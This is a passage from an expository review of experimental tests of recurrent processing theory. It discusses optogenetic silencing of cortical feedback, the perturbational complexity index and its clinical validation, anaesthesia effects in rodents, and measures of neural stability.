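The anaesthetised animals viewed moving stripes in circular patches of different sizes. As a patch grows, a typical V1 neuron responds more strongly until the patch begins to stimulate the suppressive region around the receptive field, and then the response weakens. Nurminen and colleagues defined the receptive field's size as the patch diameter that produced the strongest response. They analysed 67 neurons from three animals, and the laser significantly changed the responses of 41. The table gives averages for the 33 neurons in their main comparison.

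| Measure | Feedback intact | Feedback reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive field diameter | 1.27 degrees | 1.83 degrees |
| Response to a patch that filled the original receptive field | 43.8 spikes per second | 35.1 spikes per second |
| Response to a patch extending just beyond it | 36.4 spikes per second | 43.5 spikes per second |
| Response to the largest patches | 20.9 spikes per second | 19.8 spikes per second (no significant change) |

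The response to a patch that filled the receptive field fell by 32% when the researchers averaged the percentage change in each neuron. The averages in the table fell by only about a fifth, probably because a few fast-firing neurons have a large effect on them. Silencing feedback made no clear difference to the response to the largest patches because feedback from V2 does not extend into the outermost part of the surround. Areas V3 and MT send feedback from farther away, which the laser did not affect.

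Receptive fields did grow, but possibly by less than the headline figure. For each neuron, the researchers selected the laser strength that changed its receptive field most, which tends to exaggerate the average change. When they estimated size from smooth curves fitted to the responses, the diameter grew from 1.15 to 1.34 degrees, a significant increase but only about 17%.

Silencing feedback also affects layers that don't receive it directly. V2 sends no direct feedback to the middle layer of V1, yet receptive fields in that layer grew from 1.31 to 2.26 degrees, so other V1 layers must have passed the change on. The middle layer receives the main input from earlier stages of vision, so experimenters cannot assume that silencing feedback leaves the processing of that input unchanged.

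This matters for any test of RPT that silences terminals, because if V1 neurons respond a third less to a small stimulus, they also send a weaker signal to higher areas. An animal might then miss the stimulus for the same reason it would miss a fainter one. Nurminen and colleagues found similar effects in the first 200 ms of the response alone, but that period is long enough to contain both the sweep and a lot of recurrent processing, so the result does not show whether the very first spikes were normal.

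A feedforward control would keep feedback intact and lower the contrast of the stimulus until V1's response fell by the same amount. These marmosets were unconscious, so nobody could compare their awareness in the two conditions. Anaesthesia also reduces the influence of feedback on V1, so the same manipulation might have a larger effect in an awake animal.

### Why feedback can raise or lower a response

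These mixed effects are partly due to the shape of the neurons that receive feedback. A pyramidal cell has a long, branching extension called the apical dendrite, which reaches up to the surface of the cortex, where much of the feedback arrives. The tips are so far from the cell body that an ordinary input there has almost no effect on whether the cell fires. But when several inputs arrive together, the dendrite can produce a local spike that amplifies them.

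Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, studied this process in mice. They used light to activate small groups of neurons in LM, the mouse area considered equivalent to V2, and recorded how V1 neurons responded. Feedback tended to suppress V1 neurons that represented the same part of the visual field as the LM neurons and to excite those that represented other parts. A single group of LM neurons could do both.

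The researchers then imaged the fine branches of dendrites while the mice viewed patterns. They found 50 local events, in which at least two neighbouring inputs and a short stretch of branch became active together while the rest of the branch did not. The events covered about 11 micrometres on average and were most common when stripes filled the screen except for the neuron's receptive field. In a further experiment, activating LM neurons could produce similar events in the branches they connected to, which shows that feedback can cause them.

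The direction of these effects is hard to reconcile with the marmoset results. In marmosets, silencing V2 feedback weakened responses to small stimuli inside the receptive field, so feedback about that location had presumably been strengthening them. In mice, feedback from the matching location was more likely to suppress responses. The difference may be due to the species, to the specific layer 5 cells that Fişek and colleagues studied, or to the methods, since the marmoset study removed natural feedback while the mouse study added artificial activity. Until someone tries both methods in the same animals, we cannot predict from first principles whether silencing a given feedback pathway will strengthen or weaken V1's response to a stimulus.

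### Silencing feedback in touch

The clearest behavioural result from silencing a feedback pathway comes from a study of touch in mice. In *A Top-Down Cortical Circuit for Accurate Sensory Perception*, Manita, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) studied a loop between the primary somatosensory cortex, where touch signals first reach the cortex, and the secondary motor cortex. Touching the animal activated the somatosensory area, then the motor area, then the somatosensory area again. The returning signal triggered spikes in dendrites and kept the neurons firing. When the researchers used light to suppress the motor area's input to the somatosensory cortex, the neurons fired less and the mice became worse at telling surfaces apart.

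This experiment removed the feedback and measured performance in the same animals, so it provides the causal link missing from the work on texture figures. It is a limited test of RPT, though, because the secondary motor cortex is a frontal area, which makes the loop closer to what Lamme calls global recurrence than to an exchange between sensory areas. The loss of accuracy is also ambiguous for the theory, because the mice may have felt the surfaces less vividly, or felt them just as vividly but been less able to tell them apart.

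Other experiments have silenced the touch cortex itself after a delay. In one, described in a review comment published with *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination*, silencing the whisker area of the somatosensory cortex strongly impaired performance when it began with the touch, and impaired it less, though still significantly, when it began 100 ms later. Later silencing also impaired performance less in the *First spikes* experiment on vision. Mice discriminated images with 76% accuracy when silencing began 80 ms after V1 started to respond and 92% when it began after 300 ms, although how long V1 is needed depends on the task.

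### How silencing can mislead

The most common mistake is to attribute an impairment to lost feedback when the silenced area was itself contributing to the task. Goldbach, Akitake and colleagues (2021), in *Performance in even a simple perceptual task depends on mouse secondary visual areas*, examined this problem using a task that V1 should have been able to handle alone. Mice released a lever when a small striped patch appeared on a grey screen. V1 neurons fire more as contrast increases, so other parts of the brain could in principle detect the patch directly from V1's activity.

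The mice nevertheless needed more contrast when the researchers silenced visual areas to the side of V1. Silencing PM, an area towards the middle of the brain, had only a weak effect. When the researchers silenced LM with bright light, recordings showed a profound loss of activity directly under the light. Activity in V1 also fell somewhat, presumably because LM's feedback was removed, but too little to explain the impairment.

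The light can also reach areas outside the target. In these experiments, the suppression fell to half its maximum less than 0.4 mm from the centre of the spot. Mouse visual areas are small and lie side by side, so light aimed at LM could silence part of V1 directly and produce what looks like an effect of feedback.

Goldbach and colleagues took unusual care to rule out distraction by the light. Light pulses ran throughout every trial at unpredictable times, and on half the trials one coincided with the patch, so the mice could not use the light to work out when to respond. They did not make more false alarms during the pulses or more errors on easy, high-contrast patches. At one V1 site, a light intensity of 0.57 milliwatts per square millimetre (mW/mm²) was enough to double the contrast the mice needed to detect the patch, while the same effect required 6.6 mW/mm² at a control site outside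 V1.

This also limits what the control in the texture experiment shows. Mice evidently use V1 to detect contrast when the patch is faint. They may have still detected the contrast figures during silencing because those figures were so easy that the animals had plenty of information to spare. They might have missed a fainter figure.

Light also warms the brain, which changes how neurons fire even if they carry no opsin. Nurminen and colleagues therefore tested the laser on cortex without ArchT and used only intensities that had been safe there. Experimenters can also test whether light alone affects behaviour. In *Context-dependent activation of V1 parvalbumin interneurons enhances visual discrimination*, the strongest light abolished discrimination in mice whose inhibitory neurons carried the opsin, reducing d′ from 3.01 to −0.25. The same light made no significant difference in ordinary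 mice (3.57 against 3.31).

A control without the opsin cannot show whether the animal notices the change in its own brain activity. Cone, Scantlen and colleagues (2019), in *Different Inhibitory Interneuron Cell Classes Make Distinct Contributions to Visual Contrast Perception*, found that activating VIP neurons in V1 improved the detection of faint stimuli, whereas activating either of the other two major inhibitory types impaired it. But mice also learned to detect the VIP activation itself, which may have seemed to them something like a phosphene. Researchers can check for this by applying the light when nothing is on the screen and seeing whether the animal responds. The animals did not respond to the light alone in the 2025 experiments on V1 inhibition.

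If the light stays on for too long, the suppressive opsin ArchT can make terminals release more neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal to the next cell. An experimenter would then be strengthening the feedback while believing it was off. Nurminen and colleagues note that ArchT suppresses terminals consistently for pulses of up to 200 ms, so they repeated their analysis on that part of the response, and their results held. A behavioural test that kept terminals under light for a second or two would need separate evidence that the feedback was still suppressed.

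Even within the safe period, some feedback usually gets through, because the virus does not infect every neuron in the higher area and light weakens as it passes through tissue. Nurminen and colleagues were confident of silencing the terminals in V1's superficial layers, but V2 also sends feedback to the deep layers. If awareness survived, a defender of RPT could argue that the remaining feedback sustained it.

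Silencing can also have effects after it ends. Neurons released from suppression sometimes rebound, briefly firing more than usual. If the stimulus is still present, the brain can also start processing it again. In the 2025 study, strongly silencing V1 for only the first 120 ms made two of three mice perform worse. The third responded later than usual, by about as long as the silencing light was on, as if the first response had been delayed rather than removed.

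Longer silencing gives the brain time to compensate through other pathways. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* reports that brief silencing of V1 drastically impaired the detection of faint stimuli. When the researchers kept V1 silenced, detection recovered to its original level, and when they returned to brief silencing, the impairment came back. The mice could evidently detect the stimuli without V1 but did not do so by default.

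### What a graded dose adds

Most of these experiments compare normal activity with almost none, but the 2025 study varied the strength of the inhibition. Mice viewed one of two perpendicular striped patterns for 2 seconds. They earned milk by licking for one pattern and had to refrain from licking for the other. The researchers inhibited V1 using a range of light levels too weak to silence it completely, either throughout the presentation or from 120 or 180 ms until its end.

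| Inhibition | d′ without light | d′ at the strongest levels | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 2.86 | As low as 0.91 | Licks to the rewarded pattern fell to about half of trials |
| From 120 ms | 3.36 | 2.0 to 2.4 | False alarms rose from 16% to 33% |
| From 180 ms | 3.40 | 2.7 to 2.9 | False alarms stayed near 17% and hits fell slightly |

In all three conditions, performance declined gradually as the light became stronger, which is more convincing than a single comparison would be. An impairment only at the highest level might have been due to heating, light spreading to neighbouring areas or an abnormal state in a completely silenced cortex. Those factors are less likely to explain a gradual effect at low levels.

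The doses also allow a fairer comparison between delays. At the same dose of light, mice did clearly better when V1 was left undisturbed for an extra 60 ms. So activity between 120 and 180 ms was still contributing to the decision, even for patterns that differed by 90 degrees. The impairments were about the same size for patterns that differed by only 15 degrees.

However, the dose reflects how much V1 was inhibited, not how much feedback it lost. The pattern stayed on the screen for the full 2 seconds, so the light suppressed V1's response to continuing input from the eye as well as any response to higher areas. The inhibition also overlapped with the response period, because the mice could earn a reward only by licking during the last second.

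Nurminen and colleagues varied how much feedback they silenced by changing the laser strength. As the laser got stronger, receptive fields grew progressively larger and responses weaker. Combining their method with a behavioural task would show whether performance declines in step with feedback or holds up until almost all feedback is gone. Averages would need careful interpretation, because a smooth decline across hundreds of trials can hide an all-or-none change on each trial. The difference between gradual and all-or-none change matters for workspace theory, which predicts that awareness depends on a sudden ignition.

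### What an animal's choice can reveal

A lick or a lever release shows that information about the stimulus influenced the animal's behaviour, but RPT allows this to happen without experience. Failing the task does not prove that the animal saw nothing, either.

The mice's errors may indicate whether they saw the patterns. When inhibition lasted throughout the presentation, they often failed to lick for the rewarded pattern, as they might if they had seen nothing. When it began at 120 ms, they still licked for that pattern but also licked more often for the wrong one, which looks more like seeing something and misidentifying it. But wrong licks carried no penalty during the tests, so the mice may have licked more often because they were unsure. Changing how V1 encodes the patterns can also alter the balance of misses and wrong licks without any change in the animal's strategy.

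Comparing mice with people on the same task is more promising. In *Backward masking in mice requires visual cortex*, Gale, Strawder and colleagues (2024) had both report the location of a stimulus that was followed by a mask. When people performed worse, they also rated the stimulus as less visible. If mice make the same pattern of errors, it is reasonable to suspect that the stimulus became less visible to them too.

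This comparison does not extend to silencing. Masking and silencing V1 impaired the mice over a similar range of delays, but differed in how they affected how often and how accurately the animals responded. The human ratings apply to masking, and nobody can obtain equivalent ratings for light-controlled silencing of V1. Even if a mouse responds to a masked stimulus as people do, it might have a quite different experience, or none, during silencing.

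A better behavioural test would let the animal report that nothing appeared and reward it for correct reports. An experimenter could then look for trials on which a mouse chose "nothing" but still located the target above chance when required to pick a side. If silencing feedback terminals increased the number of such trials more than lowering the contrast did, at the same accuracy, the result would resemble blindsight closely enough to count in RPT's favour. However, as with people who deny seeing a target, the mouse might choose "nothing" only because the evidence was too weak to risk reporting one.

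## Measuring integration with a pulse and a complexity score

Silencing a feedback pathway shows how much certain neurons depend on it, but it doesn't measure integration across the whole brain. To measure that, researchers stimulate one part of the cortex and record how far the activity spreads and how varied it becomes. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced the best-known score, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, because they wanted a way to assess brain-injured patients who cannot respond. Tononi, who originated IIT, was a co-author, and the score reflects the idea that a conscious brain is both integrated and differentiated, meaning that its parts affect one another without all doing the same thing.

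### From a pulse to a number

In people, researchers usually deliver the pulse with TMS and record the response with EEG. In animals, they can pass a brief current through an electrode in the cortex. The calculation then has five steps:

1. Repeat the pulse, about 150 times in people, and average the recordings so that activity unrelated to the pulse cancels out.
2. Estimate which parts of the cortex produced the signal, and make a table with one row for each location and one column for each moment.
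3. Write 1 in a cell if the activity there exceeds what chance fluctuations before the pulse would produce, and 0 if it does not.
4. Compress the table with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which counts how many different phrases are needed to build it up.
5. Divide that count by the number of phrases expected in a random table of the same length with the same proportion of ones.

The formula is:

PCI = (C × log₂ L) / (L × H)

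C is the number of phrases, L is the number of cells, and H is the source entropy. If p₁ is the fraction of ones and p₀ the fraction of zeros, then:

H = −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₀ log₂ p₀

H is 1 when half the cells are ones, and it approaches 0 as the table becomes all zeros or all ones. A table that is almost all zeros compresses well wherever its few ones fall, and dividing by H corrects for this.

Laboratories differ in the details of the calculation. Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, sort the rows by their number of ones before compressing the table. Their printed formula uses the natural logarithm of L, which makes every score 31% lower than the version above gives. When researchers stimulate several sites, they typically keep the highest score, according to *Thermodynamics of consciousness*.

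Two strings of 16 digits show how the compression works. The algorithm reads from left to right and ends a phrase as soon as the digits form a new sequence. Any digits left at the end count as a last phrase.

| String | Phrases | C | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001101001000101 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 6 | 0.95 | 1.57 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

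After its first two digits, the second string only repeats itself, so a single phrase covers the rest. New sequences keep appearing in the first string.

The first string scores 1.57 on an index that is supposed to run from 0 to 1 because L × H / log₂ L approximates the number of phrases in a random string only when the string is very long. The formula gives 3.8 phrases for this string, but the actual count is 6, because at the start there is little to copy and the phrases have to be short. Those short phrases make much less difference in Colombi and colleagues' tables, which have 60 rows and 100 columns. For 6,000 cells, the expected number of phrases is about 478 if ones and zeros are equally common.

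A brain can get a low score in two ways, as Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) explain in *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*. The response may stay near the site of the pulse and die out quickly, which suggests poor integration, or it may spread widely but look much the same everywhere, which suggests poor differentiation. The score alone does not distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to look at the response itself.

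### The state-transition version

Researchers can compute the newer PCI-ST (ST stands for "state transitions") without estimating where in the cortex the signal came from. It reduces the averaged response to its principal components, a small set of patterns across the electrodes that account for most of the variation. For each component, it counts how many more times the signal moves between distinct levels after the pulse than before it. The total is high when the response varies across both space and time, and low when the signal follows the same course at every electrode or barely exceeds the background.

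Unlike the original PCI, PCI-ST is not capped at 1, so values from the two measures cannot be compared. PCI-ST also tends to rise with the number of trials, particularly in wakefulness, because averaging more trials gives a cleaner response. Researchers comparing two conditions therefore need a similar number of trials in each.

### Testing the score against people's reports

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) carried out the main human validation in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They first tested 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate, in various states of consciousness and unconsciousness. All could report, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been having experiences. A cut-off score of 0.31 best separated the conscious states from the unconscious ones.

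The researchers then applied this cut-off to patients who could not communicate. Patients in a minimally conscious state make limited but purposeful responses, such as following a simple command. Patients in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes and have sleep-wake cycles but show no purposeful behaviour. A second team later repeated the test on an independent sample in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*.

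| Study | Diagnosis | Patients | Above the cut-off | At or below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casarotto and colleagues | Minimally conscious | 38 | 36 | 2 |
| Casarotto and colleagues | Vegetative | 43 | 9 | 34 |
| *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness* | Minimally conscious | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness* | Vegetative | 11 | 4 | 7 |

PCI missed 5% of the minimally conscious patients in the first study and 8% in the second. This is a good result for patients with such varied injuries, especially since the cut-off came from a different group of people. Of the 34 low-scoring vegetative patients in the first study, 13 had no measurable response to the pulse.

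Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate for the vegetative patients, because nobody knows which of them are conscious. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that the high scorers may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not show. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review, cites later work in which similar scores seemed to detect recovery before it was visible at the bedside. This makes the suggestion more plausible, although a patient who recovers soon after a high score was not necessarily conscious during the test.

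The validation also relies on the assumption that people were unconscious if they reported no experience, even when asked afterwards. Defenders of RPT can reject this. If Lamme is right that people can have experiences they cannot report or remember, some people in the "unconscious" group may have had them, and the cut-off would separate states that people can later report from states that they cannot. This seems unlikely to matter much for deep anaesthesia, but it means the validation can't be used to argue against experience without access.

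### Recent clinical work

The full method is hard to use outside specialist centres. It needs at least 60 EEG channels. The response must also reach an amplitude of about 10 microvolts in its first 50 ms, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the pulse was too weak. The coil's click and the tap on the scalp also produce EEG responses. Patients must stay awake, since drowsiness can lower the score even in healthy people. PCI-ST needs fewer channels and less computing, and in a direct comparison its sensitivity was 91.9%, slightly below the original's.

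Much of the recent clinical research therefore uses PCI-ST. The review describes a study of 33 people who had just had a stroke, 14 of whom developed delirium. Delirium is an acute and fluctuating disturbance of attention, thinking and consciousness. Those 14 had lower scores, and lower scores were associated with longer delirium. In a randomly chosen pair of one patient with delirium and one without, the patient with delirium would have the lower score about 94% of the time. A second study of 34 patients, still unpublished when the review appeared, found the same difference whichever side of the brain the researchers stimulated.

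Other groups have followed patients through treatment. Patients with disorders of consciousness who responded to repeated magnetic stimulation had started with higher PCI-ST values than those who did not. In minimally conscious patients who received electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, the values rose as the patients improved. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* reports a similar result with a different measure, finding that after a pulse, brain activity varied along fewer independent dimensions in patients with disorders of consciousness than in healthy people.

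The delirium results make it harder to treat the score as a simple measure of whether someone is conscious. People with delirium are often confused and inattentive, but they still see, hear and sometimes hallucinate. A lower score in a stroke patient may therefore reflect less organised brain activity rather than a lack of experience.

### Recording from the neurons behind the score

EEG records the neurons that produce a complex response only from a distance. In *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice*, Claar, Rembado and colleagues (2023) combined EEG with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles that each record from 384 sites at once. They placed 30 EEG electrodes on the skull and inserted up to three probes into the cortex and thalamus. A separate electrode delivered brief pulses of current to the superficial or deep layers of either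 a motor area or the area for touch.

The mice were awake at first and could rest or run on a wheel. The researchers then anaesthetised them with isoflurane and repeated the pulses.

| Comparison | Mean PCI-ST | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Awake; isoflurane | 45.5; 16.5 | 31 sessions with 24 mice |
| Awake, deep pulse; awake, superficial pulse | 52.7; 35.6 | 18 and 13 sessions |
| Resting quietly; running; isoflurane | 55.2; 39.9; 14.0 | 8 mice |
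| Before isoflurane; during; 0–30 minutes after; 30–60 minutes after | 48.0; 14.3; 32.7; 36.4 | 13 mice |

The score fell under isoflurane in every session, so the difference between waking and anaesthesia is reliable. But it also fell by 28% when awake mice began to run, and it was a third lower when the pulse went into superficial layers instead of deep ones. Running mice are presumably no less conscious than resting ones, and the depth of an electrode doesn't affect how conscious an animal is. Comparing scores is therefore fair only if the animal's activity and the location of the pulse stay constant.

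A pulse to the deep cortical layers of an awake mouse usually produced two peaks in the EEG, at about 25 ms and 180 ms. The neurons near the electrode fired briefly, fell silent for about 125 ms and then fired again. Neurons in the connected parts of the thalamus followed the same sequence, often firing in rapid bursts when they resumed. The second EEG peak was missing under isoflurane.

Claar and colleagues attribute this late response to a loop between cortex and thalamus, mainly because of the order in which the neurons fired. In the initial response, cortical neurons fired first, at about 4 ms, and thalamic neurons followed at about 11 ms. After the silence, the thalamus resumed firing first, at about 148 ms, and the cortex followed at about 184 ms. In all 13 mice with suitable recordings, the second EEG peak was also larger on trials when more thalamic neurons fired in bursts (average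 correlation 0.5).

This is a reasonable inference, but the researchers did not silence the thalamus, so they did not show that the late response depends on it. Something else could have restarted activity in both structures, with the thalamus reacting sooner. The loop may also matter less in people. The two clear peaks do not appear in human responses to TMS, and the mouse cortex has proportionally more neurons that project to the thalamus and fewer that connect cortical areas.

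### Anaesthesia in rats

Arena and colleagues had already measured PCI in 12 rats with electrodes over both hemispheres. They stimulated a motor area while the rats were awake and again under propofol, sevoflurane or ketamine, testing different drugs on different days. They increased each dose until the rat stopped reacting to a tail pinch. The brain's response to stimulation was complex in waking rats and far simpler under propofol and sevoflurane.

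In the simple responses, high-frequency activity dropped soon after the pulse. Arena and colleagues interpret this as an "off period", a brief pause in firing after neurons are activated. The response then lost its consistent timing across trials, and the connections between areas weakened. Similar drops occur in vegetative patients and in dreamless sleep. On this account, the brain loses complexity because its neurons stop firing before they can pass the activity on.

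The mouse recordings complicate the explanation because Claar and colleagues found the long silence in awake mice, whose scores were high, and not in anaesthetised ones. A silence evidently does not prevent a complex response if the neurons then resume firing in an organised way. The disagreement may partly reflect what the instruments can detect. Arena and colleagues inferred the silence from the EEG and did not record single neurons. In the anaesthetised mice, cortical neurons fired only about once a second, so a pause of a tenth of a second is hard to see.

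Ketamine is the most informative of the three drugs. It left the rats as unresponsive as the others did, but the measures that all fell under propofol and sevoflurane no longer changed together. People given ketamine often have dreams or hallucinations while unresponsive, and their PCI stays high, so PCI does more than detect whether a person can respond. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* compares this state with REM sleep, in which people often dream, and compares xenon and propofol with deep sleep.

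### What a lower score means for RPT

These findings give RPT some general support. A complex response that lasts for hundreds of milliseconds requires neurons to keep influencing one another after the first wave of activity, and such responses disappear when people lose consciousness. In Claar and colleagues' mice, the first spikes reached the thalamus just as quickly under isoflurane as in quiet wakefulness, but the later exchange disappeared. This resembles the pattern RPT predicts, in which feedforward processing survives and recurrent processing fails.

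But anaesthetics have far too many effects for us to trace the loss to one pathway. In the same mice, isoflurane cut the resting firing rate of cortical neurons from 3.5 to 1.1 spikes per second and that of thalamic neurons from 9.0 to 0.8. It also interferes directly with the process that makes thalamic neurons fire in bursts, whereas other anaesthetics allow bursting to continue. Any of these effects could lower the score even if feedback between visual areas were intact.

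Comparing drugs can narrow the possibilities, but only slowly. If every drug that abolished experience also weakened feedback from higher visual areas, while ketamine spared both, feedback would become a stronger candidate. Researchers would still have to separate it from everything else those drugs have in common. They also lack basic measurements for some drugs. *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, a trial protocol, cites only one human study that combined TMS and EEG with the sedative dexmedetomidine. That study found larger responses to frontal pulses and no change in responses to parietal ones. The drug's effect on complexity was unknown, and researchers can't infer it from the size of a response.

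PCI and RPT also address different questions. PCI distinguishes global states, such as waking and anaesthesia, while RPT is mainly about why an awake person sees one stimulus and misses another. Someone dreaming under ketamine can have a high PCI and no awareness of a picture in front of them, and someone who misses a masked triangle is fully awake. The two questions are connected, since nobody sees the triangle under propofol, but a theory could be right about one and wrong about the other.

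PCI is hard to apply to single stimuli because each score averages responses to about 150 pulses over several minutes, which hides any changes in consciousness during that time. To compare seen and unseen triangles, experimenters would need to deliver a pulse on every trial and calculate separate scores for the two kinds of trial. They would need enough trials of each kind, and the pulse itself might affect what people saw.

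RPT and PCI also differ in spatial scale. According to RPT, local recurrence alone can produce an experience, whereas PCI measures the response across much of the cortex, and a response that stays local gives a low score, which is taken as a sign of unconsciousness. A vegetative patient with a brief response confined to visual cortex would score low, but RPT might still imply that the patient sees something, depending on how much recurrence that response contained. A defender of RPT who accepts PCI as a test of consciousness should explain why local recurrence in such a patient does not count. The natural answer is that it is too weak or too brief, but RPT gives no threshold for strength or duration.

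### Does a complex response imply an experience?

The formula works on any table of ones and zeros. Both of the 16-digit strings score above the human cut-off of 0.31, and nobody would conclude that they are conscious. The cut-off is meaningful only because researchers compared scores with people's reports, using a particular recording method and a particular kind of table. It therefore can't simply be applied to other systems, such as artificial agents or neurons in a dish.

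Colombi and colleagues applied the measure to cultured neurons. They separated cortical neurons from rat embryos, grew them on grids of 60 electrodes for five to seven weeks and recorded from nine cultures. Neurons grown this way connect at random and tend to fire together in slow bursts, rather like the cortex in deep sleep. The researchers delivered 120 electrical pulses at each of two sites, both before and after adding carbachol, a drug that imitates one of the chemical signals that keep the cortex active during waking.

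The researchers used two measures of complexity. For the first, they divided the electrodes into two groups in many different ways and calculated how much information the spontaneous firing of one group carried about the other. Carbachol raised this measure markedly. They calculated the second, PCI, from the spikes that followed each pulse, and it increased only moderately. In slices of cortex and in intact brains, drugs or states that suppress slow waves affect PCI much more clearly than carbachol did here.

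Colombi and colleagues suggest that the cultures lack the right architecture and may be missing strong lateral connections, recurrent excitation and feedback loops. This would fit RPT, because a complex response would then require organised recurrence. But cultures differ from brains in many other ways, including their size and their lack of layers and a thalamus, so the comparison does not show that recurrence is responsible. A better test would compare cultures that differ only in whether they have feedback loops.

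The slices are a harder case for the view that complexity is sufficient for experience. Claar and colleagues cite an experiment on slices of ferret cortex, in which the response to a pulse was more complex when the slice's activity resembled waking than when it resembled sleep. A slice has no eyes, body or connection to the rest of a brain, but its responses show the same kind of difference as those of waking and sleeping people. PCI may measure a capacity of cortical circuits that conscious brains need and that isolated tissue can have to some extent. This seems more reasonable than concluding that the slice has a faint experience when its activity resembles waking.

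Proponents of RPT face the same choice, because cultured neurons also excite one another repeatedly, with or without carbachol. PCI can't supply what Lamme concedes the theory lacks, because a high score doesn't show which connections produced it.

### Silencing one pathway and measuring both

The rodent experiments on PCI changed the state of the whole brain, while the silencing experiments in the previous section changed one pathway but did not measure complexity. Combining the two methods would show whether a feedback pathway affects PCI, awareness of a stimulus, or both.

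Mice could do the task suggested earlier, in which they choose left, right or "nothing" after a faint target. On half the trials, light would silence the terminals that LM sends to V1. An electrode in the deep layers of visual cortex would deliver a pulse on some trials, and the researchers would calculate PCI-ST with and without the light. The other trials would have no pulse, because the mice might notice it or see something like a phosphene. Claar and colleagues used up to 120 pulses for each average, spaced about 4 seconds apart. Delivering 120 pulses in each light condition would take about 16 minutes, or about half an hour if the researchers also separated seen from unseen targets and the mice saw half of them.

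Claar and colleagues calculated PCI-ST from the first 800 ms after the pulse, but the opsin ArchT suppresses terminals reliably for only about 200 ms. The experimenters would have to find an opsin that works for longer or show that a shorter window still separates waking from anaesthesia. They should also calculate a second score from probes within visual cortex, because electrodes spread over the whole skull might not detect the loss of one pathway. Silencing the thalamic connections on separate trials would test Claar and colleagues' explanation of the late response in the same animals.

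If the light made the mice behave as if they had blindsight while the whole-brain score stayed the same, the animals would apparently have remained awake and lost awareness of one stimulus, as RPT predicts. If the score also fell, the light might have made the mice drowsy or disturbed the cortex more widely. A simple hearing task during the same sessions would help, since a mouse that still detected quiet tones would probably not have lost consciousness in general.

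The result could also count against RPT. If the score within visual cortex fell sharply and recordings confirmed that the feedback had stopped, but the mice saw the target as well as before, neither that pathway nor the integration it supported would be necessary for seeing the target.

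## Measuring continuity and stability

PCI summarizes the brain's whole response to a pulse in one number, so it doesn't show how long the response to a picture lasts or whether the pattern of activity stays the same throughout. Researchers measure these properties in several ways and often call them all "stability". In *Robust, Transient Neural Dynamics during Conscious Perception*, Biyu He (2018) separates response duration, variability between trials and steadiness over time, because a result for one may not hold for the others.

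### Four readouts

Suppose a person sees the same picture on 100 trials while sensors record brain activity. At each moment in a trial, the sensor readings form a vector, with one number per sensor. The table shows four ways to use these vectors.

| Readout | Question | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | How long does the response last? | Subtract the activity before the stimulus, average the trials and find when the response returns to baseline. If it shrinks by a constant factor λ at each step, its half-life is ln 0.5 / ln λ steps |
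| Temporal generalisation | Does the same pattern carry the information at different moments? | Train a decoder at one moment, test it at every other moment, and repeat for all training times |
| Trial variability | How much does the response differ between trials? | For each pair of trials a and b, find the angle arccos(a·b / (length of a × length of b)), then average the angles |
| Recovery | How fast does activity return after a disturbance? | Subtract the undisturbed activity from the disturbed activity and find when the size of the difference has halved |

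If a decoder (a classifier) trained on data from 200 ms still works at 600 ms, the pattern has stayed much the same. If only a decoder trained on data from 600 ms works at that point, a different pattern now carries the information.

The angle between two patterns depends on their shapes, not their strength. With two sensors, the responses (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 0 degrees apart, although the second is twice as strong. The responses (3, 4) and (4, 3) are equally strong but about 16 degrees apart.

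Activity can run through the same rapid sequence of patterns on every trial, which makes it reproducible but not steady. It can also settle into a steady pattern that differs from trial to trial. Averaging across trials can also distort the measures. *General Markers of Conscious Visual Perception and Their Timing* points out that if unseen trials vary more, their averaged response will be less reliable, which can change when seen and unseen trials appear to diverge.

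Recovery is the only readout in the table that requires a perturbation.

### A two-area example

A small model shows why a long response is poor evidence of feedback. It has a lower area and a higher area, and at each step their activity changes as follows:

new lower = 0.7 × lower + 0.25 × higher

new higher = 0.25 × lower + 0.7 × higher

These numbers form a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.7). Each 0.7 is an area's self-persistence, the share of its activity that it keeps. The top-right 0.25 is the feedback connection, and the bottom-left 0.25 is the feedforward connection. A brief stimulus sets the lower area's activity to 1 and the higher area's to 0, then disappears.

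Some patterns of activity shrink at each step without changing shape, and the matrix's eigenvalues are the fractions that remain. If both areas have equal activity, each keeps 0.7 + 0.25 = 0.95 of it. If their activity is equal but opposite in sign, each keeps 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. The response to the stimulus is a mixture of these two patterns. The opposite-sign pattern fades within a few steps, and the equal pattern halves every ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 steps.

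Setting feedback to zero lowers the largest eigenvalue to 0.7, which gives a half-life of 1.9 steps. But raising the lower area's self-persistence to 0.95 brings the largest eigenvalue back to 0.95, even without feedback. The table lists the lower area's activity first, then the higher area's.

| Step | Feedback intact | No feedback | No feedback, lower area keeps 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.25 | 0.70, 0.25 | 0.95, 0.25 |
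| 2 | 0.55, 0.35 | 0.49, 0.35 | 0.90, 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.17, 0.30 | 0.77, 0.61 |
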